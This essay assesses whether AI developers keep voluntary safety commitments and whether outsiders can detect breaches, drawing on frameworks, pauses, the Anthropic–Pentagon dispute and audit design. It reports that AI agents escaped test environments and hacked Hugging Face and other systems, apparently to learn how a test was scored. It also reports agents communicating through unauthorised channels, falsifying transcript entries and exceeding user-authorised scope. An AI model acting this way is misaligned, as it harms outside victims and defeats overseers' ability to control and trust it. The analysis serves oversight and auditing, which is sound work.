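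METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, keeps a list of the companies that have published AI safety frameworks. In March 2025 it showed 11 frameworks, including a draft from xAI. Nvidia's brought the total to 12, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives the same total for May. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed 12 in December, when the number of signatories had grown to 20.

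| Position in December 2025 | Signatories of the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|
| Had published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Had published something else | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| Had not published a framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

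The deadline seems to have prompted some firms to publish frameworks. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that developers announced more than half of the 12 frameworks in 2025. Since only Nvidia's came after March, at least six must have come out in the first three months of the year, close to the summit. This is decent evidence that a code with a deadline can get a firm to act. But a framework takes little effort to write. Once the deadline had passed, the remaining signatories had less reason to hurry, and none of them published one between May and December.

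*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that all three Chinese signatories were among those without a framework. One was Zhipu, which released its GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 models the following year. If a firm has no published framework, outsiders can't hold it to the Seoul promise on risky models, because they can't show that it crossed a threshold it never announced. Mistral had not published a framework either. It has since signed the European Code of Practice, which requires it to give the AI Office a framework for any model with systemic risk, so the law may lead it to produce the framework it did not produce under the Seoul promise.

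### What the frameworks commit a firm to

Firms that did publish a framework often promised little in it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. This is a severe standard for such a young industry, as they acknowledge. But a firm that copied the best practice on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, so a large part of the shortfall isn't due to the difficulty of the subject.

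The weakest parts were those that would cost a developer most. All 12 scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Most did not make clear who had the final decision, and they used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, so a firm could keep its commitment without taking those steps.

Some frameworks also let a developer relax its requirements if its rivals do. Stelling and colleagues found several that measure risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to check beforehand that any such change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and to announce the change. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause in a footnote.

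These clauses can let one developer's breach release the others from their promises. In the earlier example, where six developers are each 95% likely to keep a promise, there is a 26% chance that at least one breaks it. If all six promises include such a clause, the other developers are then free to break theirs too, whereas without the clauses they would still be bound.

A promise that binds a developer only while its rivals keep similar promises is defensible. A developer that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead, and a promise gives little assurance if nobody expects the firm to keep it under pressure. The condition could also discourage breaches if each firm knew that its own breach would release all the others. But that only works if developers can see what their rivals are doing, and a firm that wants to relax its commitments has a strong incentive to believe that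 a rival already has.

### Promises that firms dropped or narrowed

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ten months later, *Fortune*, citing several unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the team had never received that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. OpenAI had by then dissolved the team. The company made this promise on its own and not under a code, but the promise is one of the few safety commitments specific enough for outsiders to say what full compliance would have been.

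Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the safety frameworks, many times. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions from September 2023 to May 2025 and five more since February 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it switched on a stricter level of protection. That month's version of the policy narrowed the level's security requirement, which no longer included stopping sophisticated insiders. Anthropic did take on the burden of the stricter level, but it made the level easier to reach first.

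The February 2026 version went further. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer do so if it had no significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic has done more than most developers to promote such policies, so this change is probably the best single piece of evidence for the sceptics. Competition is the obvious explanation. A developer that is far ahead gives up little by pausing, so g is small in the compliance inequality, g ≤ p(L + F), and Anthropic in effect kept its promise only for that case.

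The change probably did not breach the Seoul text, which lets signatories revise their approaches if they explain the changes publicly. If Anthropic went ahead with a model because competitors were close behind, even though it could not bring the model's risk below its own threshold, that would be harder to reconcile with the text.

Even so, Anthropic rewrote the pledge openly when it could have left the words in place and ignored them. A company that felt no obligation to its promise would have had little reason to accept the criticism that came with changing it. Anthropic seems to have felt somewhat bound by the pledge, though not enough to keep it once having to honour it became a real prospect.

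### The pauses of 2026

In the same year, developers held back work on their most valuable products several times. Most of these decisions followed the incidents in which AI agents got out of test and training environments.

| Announced or reported | Developer | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on its GPT-6 Astra model that did not meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Training of its latest models for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run, until 28 August |
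| 31 August | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations, and its riskier training environments for several weeks |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and running its most capable models with tools |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

Reuters reported the first of these in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), and OpenAI described the August decisions in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic described its pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) covers the September pause. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's report that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised.

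The White House Accord can't have required any of this, because nobody signed it until 29 September. OpenAI's own framework is more likely to have done so. Since April 2025 it has required safeguards during development, not only before release, for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. It then stopped the work that did not meet its stricter controls, much as the framework would have required. Of all the pauses, this one comes closest to a firm doing something expensive because it had committed to it in writing beforehand.

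OpenAI also had other reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its agents had attacked another company, and a second attack would have brought more lawsuits and made the first look less like an accident. The FTC was already investigating, and a senator opened an inquiry in September. Customers don't want a model that ignores the limits they set, so OpenAI might have held the model back even without a safety framework. Because OpenAI had these reasons to do what it had promised, it is impossible to tell how much the promise affected its decision.

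Anthropic paused some of its training six months after giving up its general pledge to pause. Its new policy may have contained other duties that applied, but the episode suggests that an embarrassing accident and the threat of liability can produce a pause without a firm promise to make one. OpenAI's pauses are therefore weaker evidence that codes work than they first appear.

It is also hard to judge how much OpenAI gave up. A two-week pause uses up about an eighth of the four-month lead that the leading models had over open-weight models in early 2026. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run. The open-ended pause later that month and the shelved release look like bigger sacrifices. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident of its additional safeguards, so the company that was losing money by waiting also decided when to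 resume.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

No code of conduct called for the most expensive stand that an AI developer is known to have taken. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, insisted on the right to use any technology it buys for any lawful purpose. Talks broke down in February 2026.

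According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the government then did much more than choose another supplier. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously kept for foreign adversaries. He also required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic.

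Anthropic stood to lose a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The company estimates its total losses in the billions, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has confirmed that figure. Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's announcement.

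Two courts disagree about why the government acted. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down a designation the government had made under one statute. She found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them in public. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she saw contradictions in the government's case. Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply its technology, and days later he called it a risk.

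A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation under a different statute, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority saw no connection with Anthropic's public advocacy and concluded that the department had acted because the company refused a contract term. Developers have little encouragement to keep a rule like Anthropic's if the government punished the company for defending it publicly, on Lin's account, or excluded the company for keeping it, on the court's.

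The government does have a serious argument. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes its evidence that researchers at one agency had found Claude unwilling to help with some of their questions, and that Anthropic had objected that an operation under consideration would breach its terms. An army can't rely on a tool that may refuse to work during a battle. Lin herself agreed that the department may choose whichever supplier it likes. The department also describes the restrictions as broader than Anthropic does. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying that the terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development.

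The dispute was still unresolved in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

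Self-interest explains Anthropic's refusal less well than it explains the pauses. Giving in would have ended the trouble at once, and fear of the government was a reason to do so. Conviction is the simplest explanation, perhaps together with concern for how staff and customers would react. The company could also afford to refuse. In November it raised $81.3 billion in what Adevărul calls the largest share offering ever, and the disputed contract was worth about a quarter of one per cent of that. But in February Anthropic could not have been sure of raising so much.

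Anthropic loosened its pledge to pause development in the same week that it refused to lift its limits on military use for the Pentagon. A pause could have made the company fall behind the leading developers, whereas keeping the limits lost it one large customer and some of that customer's suppliers. This is what we would expect if firms keep promises only when they don't lose too much by it. Anthropic could answer that the two rules also differ in what they achieve. Other developers would still build the dangerous model if Anthropic paused alone, but refusing to supply Claude for surveillance at least prevents Claude from being used for it.

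The case changes other developers' incentives to keep their promises. In the earlier example, a firm that would gain $200 million by breaking its promise kept it because the expected cost of a breach was $240 million. If a government makes that firm pay $100 million for keeping the promise, the gain from breaking it rises to $300 million and the firm breaks the promise. When Anthropic asked for the new hearing, it argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the statute against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its needs. The administration asks developers to police themselves under the Accord, but it has shown that it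 may penalise them for limits it dislikes.

### What would settle the question

A convincing test would need a firm to keep a commitment at a loss that outsiders can measure, while a rival gains by breaking the same commitment. Suppose two developers have both promised not to release a model above a stated level of cyber capability without certain safeguards, and both reach that level in the same month. One releases its model at once and takes some of the other's customers. If the other still waits three months until its safeguards work, and no law, lawsuit or accident of its own gives it another reason to wait, then the promise has led it to act against its self-interest.

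None of the cases so far meets all these conditions. Developers gave up little to adopt the Seoul frameworks. OpenAI gave up a lot by pausing, but it did so after its own accidents, and nobody has shown that a rival gained by breaking a promise that OpenAI kept. The Pentagon dispute comes closest, since Anthropic was worse off for keeping its rule and OpenAI got a contract. But Anthropic's rule was its own, and OpenAI had signed no code that forbade military use, so OpenAI broke no shared commitment by taking the work.

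Evidence against codes is easier to find than evidence for them, because even one clear breach that goes unpunished is some evidence. It can mislead too. The public record probably makes firms look somewhat less reliable than they are, because the press covers dropped pledges but has nothing to report when a developer quietly decides not to train a risky model. Vague wording makes firms look more reliable, since it lets them avoid a breach by reinterpreting their promises.

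More specific promises would make a good test more likely. The Accord's deadlines for hiring auditors are specific, but meeting them costs too little to reveal much. A promise to delay release for a fixed number of weeks after a model crosses a published threshold would be much more informative. The firm could use its earlier launches to estimate the revenue lost to the delay, and everyone could see whether it waited.

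## Whether outsiders can tell that a commitment was broken

Outsiders can easily check whether a developer waited the promised number of weeks, but most of what the White House Accord calls for happens inside the company. An American inspector under New START could count the cones on a Russian missile, but there is no similar test for "robust internal controls". Two honest experts might disagree about whether a firm has them, which lowers p, the chance of detection in the compliance inequality.

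### Making a promise checkable

The Accord's second layer, the internal team that checks a firm's controls, is a fair example of the problem. The text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* asks each firm to "empower" such a team, which it could arguably do with three junior employees and a shared inbox. The signatories could instead have promised something like this:

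| Part | Checkable wording | How an outsider could check it | What a firm could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named team | The firm names the team's head and says how many people work on it full time | Read the announcement and ask the staff | Appoint people who never object |
| A date | The team starts work by 31 December 2026 | Compare the dates | Start with half the posts empty |
| Power to stop a release | The head can block a release in writing, and only the board can overrule this | Have an auditor read the written decisions | Put pressure on the head not to use the power |
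| A published report | Every six months, the team publishes the faults it found and what the firm did about them | See whether the report appears | Leave out the worst faults |

Under this wording, a missing report is clearly a breach. If the board overrules the head of the team, a document records the decision.

However, a precisely worded commitment can fail to cover the next problem. The attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI (2026) described the more capable of them as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release, so a power to stop releases would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI could have kept all four promises and still had the accident. The signatories could extend the power to cover training and testing, but they would be responding to an accident that had already happened.

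The Accord's general wording works better here because its rule against models hacking into other systems covers the Hugging Face attack whether or not the model was due for release. It is also fairly easy to tell whether a model has broken into someone's system. But a firm whose model did so could still say that its controls were robust and that it was unlucky. It would probably be best to keep the general duty and add an annex of precise promises. The firms would revise the annex at their regular meetings, and each version would bind them until they published a new one.

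### Who might notice a breach

The table lists several kinds of people who can provide evidence about a developer, roughly from least to most independent of it.

| Source | Who controls the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports | The developer | It can leave out whatever embarrasses it |
| Documents given to auditors | The developer, though the auditor can ask for more | An auditor may not know that a document is missing |
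| Evaluators working inside the firm | The evaluators, within the access they have | The firm can limit or end that access |
| Whistleblowers | An employee | Speaking up can end a career, and one person sees only part of the firm |
| Victims | The organisation that suffered the harm | They see nothing of a breach that did not reach them |
| The press | Journalists and their sources | Journalists mostly depend on someone else in this table |

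The most independent sources usually have the least information. A victim has no reason to protect the developer but learns only what happened on its own systems, while the developer can see nearly everything and has the most reason to keep quiet.

Suppose that one breach in ten reaches an outside system and that the system's owner notices 80% of those. The chance of detection is then 8%, and with L + F at $800 million, the expected cost of a breach is $64 million. If evaluators inside the firm also catch 30% of the breaches that outside owners don't notice, the chance of detection rises to about 36% and the expected cost to about $285 million. That would be enough to deter a firm that stood to gain $200 million from a breach, whereas detection by outside owners alone would not.

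### Proof that does not rely on trust

Technical evidence could reduce the need to trust anyone's account. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, assessed 20 ways to govern AI models while people are using them, under four arrangements: national law, international agreement, industry self-regulation and control by cloud platforms. Of the resulting 80 ratings, only three are "Blocks", meaning that the arrangement itself rules the method out. All three are for verification methods under self-regulation:

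- A protected part of a chip signs a statement about which model and software handled a request.
- A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model's weights.
- The hardware attaches a certificate to each answer, recording the work that produced it.

Ansari's reason is that each method needs an independent body to give the signature or proof its meaning. Under pure self-regulation, only the firms being checked set the standards. If a developer vouches for its own signatures, an outsider still has to trust the developer. Zero-knowledge proofs also need an independent body, though this is less obvious. Anyone with the right software can check the mathematics, but somebody still has to confirm that the model in the proof is the one the firm tested for safety.

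The result depends heavily on how Ansari defines self-regulation. He excludes any arrangement with independent auditors or accredited laboratories, and says that these could raise the ratings. The Accord calls for an external auditor, so by that definition it isn't self-regulation, at least if the auditor is independent. The ratings of methods under each arrangement are also one person's judgement, and nobody else has re-scored them.

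Law would not make all three methods available either. Ansari rates the proofs and the certificates as irrelevant under national law for now, because nobody has put them into commercial use. Signed statements from protected hardware are closer to being available, since cloud companies already have the hardware. However, the companies don't offer the statements to people who send requests to a model.

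Even if all three worked, they would mostly show which model answered a question and give little evidence of whether an internal team had done its job. Proof that a firm ran its safety tests and got the results it reports would be more useful for checking whether it follows a code. Ansari found that Amazon's cloud service, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report test results, but none offers cryptographic proof of them.

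### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

In 2026, agents from several developers got into outside systems. The incidents below show how quickly outsiders learn that controls have failed, though none breached the Accord because all of them happened before it.

| Incident | When it happened | How outsiders learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Mainly 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face noticed it and disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible | 5 days, and 10 days until OpenAI came forward |
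| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | The government heard of it on 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's four cases | Tests going back to April | Anthropic disclosed three on 30 July and a fourth in September | At least three months for the earliest |
| Google | A test in May | Google confirmed it in September, after a press report | About four months |

Mascellino counts the four Anthropic cases, and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) gives the history of the first three.

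The delay was shortest when the victim was a technology company with its own security team. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected the intrusion and analysed it largely with its own AI. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, six days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from a talk OpenAI gave. OpenAI found out that its own agents were the attackers when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them.

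OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May, about seven weeks before the alarm, an internal team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. If OpenAI had published a report on its controls in June, its leaders could have sincerely written that the controls were working, and an auditor who relied on their account would probably have agreed. OpenAI disclosed its role within a day of making the connection on 20 July, so the problem here was a failure to notice, not concealment.

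The other delays are harder to interpret. An 84-day delay could mean that a developer was slow to notice the incident, or that it noticed at once and was slow to tell anyone. Better monitoring would help with the first problem, and a reporting deadline would help with the second. Google's case is the most worrying for anyone who relies on voluntary disclosure, because the company confirmed the incident only after journalists reported it.

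The table can include only incidents that somebody revealed, so it probably makes detection look better than it is. On 28 July, OpenAI said that its models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services during the Hugging Face incident. They had got into a few more during other tests. OpenAI was still notifying the owners. In two of the four accounts, the models had only read information, which an owner could easily miss.

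### What METR's review could establish

OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR took no fee, but for its analysis it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at about $400,000.

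The review found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had first said that the models attacked to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, but METR concluded from the review that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

METR originally planned to spend only two days at OpenAI. During its first two visits, it worked with about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited it back and provided a much broader one. METR ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, so an auditor who accepted the original set would have seen only about 22% of them. METR then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them and concluded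 that the agents in its records were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

METR did not assess how good OpenAI's safeguards were, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question, along with the full extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. The agreed review period, 26 June to 13 July, also left out the warning signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network. METR could therefore describe what the agents had done but not determine whether OpenAI had kept "robust internal controls", which someone checking compliance with the Accord would need to know.

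METR did not get all the access it considers necessary for a thorough investigation. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, METR got the transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but it could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the attack. METR's agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

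There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they had to rely on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. METR found no lies in the model's analysis, but said it might have missed some. The agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts. The examples METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

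OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the review. METR says that, apart from cases marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admits that it needs good relationships with developers and worried that a report could discourage other firms from inviting investigators. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings. Any evaluator who depends on an invitation will face the same pressure.

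### Who the auditor answers to

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to have embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work within a developer for long periods. METR's six days give some idea of what such evaluators could add, above all the chance to ask for more evidence when the first batch is incomplete. An evaluator who was already there in May might have heard about the agents' behaviour from the team that saw it. But how much evaluators can add depends on whether the firm can remove them and on what they may publish.

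The Accord's external audits raise similar questions, because each company hires its own auditor. An auditor who reports serious faults may lose the client, and the other five signatories might then prefer a more lenient auditor.

There is good experimental evidence that auditors' independence from the companies they audit affects what they report. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, some factories had auditors who were randomly assigned and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully,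 and their factories then cut pollution. AI developers could copy this system by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. This would be harder than in Gujarat, because far fewer people are qualified to audit a frontier developer, and many of them may hope to work for one.

The Accord does not require anyone to publish an audit, so the public may learn only that an auditor exists. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of unfixed weaknesses would help an attacker. A published summary could still include what the auditor examined, what access the firm refused, how many serious faults the auditor found and when the firm must fix them. The auditor could add a statement like METR's on whether the firm had removed anything important.

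If the auditor finds a serious fault, nobody outside the company can use the Accord to make the board committee act on it. The directors must also consider the shareholders, who may want the model released. Where a statute requires the audit, a state official may be able to intervene.

Ansari suggests learning from aviation, where accident investigators are separate from both the airlines and the regulator, and where reporting an incident is separate from being liable for it. This arrangement would suit AI incidents well, since developers would have less reason to fear that their own reports will end up in court. But victims and prosecutors would find it harder to prove their case.

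### What would settle the matter

The best evidence that outsiders can detect a breach would be published audits that find fault with a developer and lead to changes the auditor later confirms. One such audit would show that detection is possible. Several, at different firms and by auditors who kept their contracts afterwards, would suggest that the system works. If every audit finds no fault and a victim or journalist then reveals a failure the auditor should have caught, the Accord's third layer is largely ineffective.

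A clean audit would be hard to interpret by itself, because the developer might have kept its commitments or the auditor might have missed a breach. Developers could make audits more informative by planting faults. A firm's board might, for example, arrange for someone to switch off a monitoring system in a harmless test environment, or remove the record of a safety test, without telling the auditor. If auditors found 18 of 20 such faults, outsiders would have a rough estimate of p, the chance of detection, for faults of that kind. If they found only three, a clean report would be almost no evidence that the developer had kept its commitments.
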